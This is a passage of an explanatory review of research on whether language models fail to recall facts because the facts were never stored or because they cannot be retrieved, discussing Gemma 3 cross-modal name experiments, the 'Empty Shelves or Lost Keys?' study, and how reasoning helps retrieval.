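Wen and colleagues' experiment could also be repeated in two stages. Gemma 3 would first learn some people's names from both photographs and descriptions, then new people's names from descriptions alone. If it then recognised the new people in photographs much more than 35% of the time, it would have learned a general way to retrieve names across modalities.

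In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third.

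The definitions may exaggerate this difference. A fact counted as stored if it passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of the facts would count as stored and only 66% as known, even though the two kinds of test would be equally difficult.

The effect of reasoning is better evidence. In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts that did not count as stored. Some stored facts may have been easier to work out, but most of the questions did not require multi-step deduction. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored.

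They also found that the share of facts Gemma 3 had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall stored facts became more common. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that the transfer rate did not change in larger models.

Chain-of-thought prompting and drawing first help without giving the model the answer, which suggests that the model has the fact but can't retrieve it. GLM-Omni's success with flags after interleaved alignment suggests the same, since the practice questions never covered those flags. When a model still fails after being given the entity's name, as *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* found for about 37% of questions from PopVQA, it more likely lacks the fact, and the remedy is to teach or supply it.

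Wen and colleagues' captioned pictures are harder to classify. The description-trained model named everyone correctly from new descriptions, so it had stored the names and could retrieve them from text. It may have lacked a link between a photograph and a description. Researchers could test this without further training by having the original Gemma 3 describe each test photograph and giving that description to the trained model. A score well above 35% would show that describing the photograph in words was enough to retrieve many of the missing names. A low score would be harder to interpret, because Gemma 3's descriptions might leave out details that Gemini 2.0 had been told to include.
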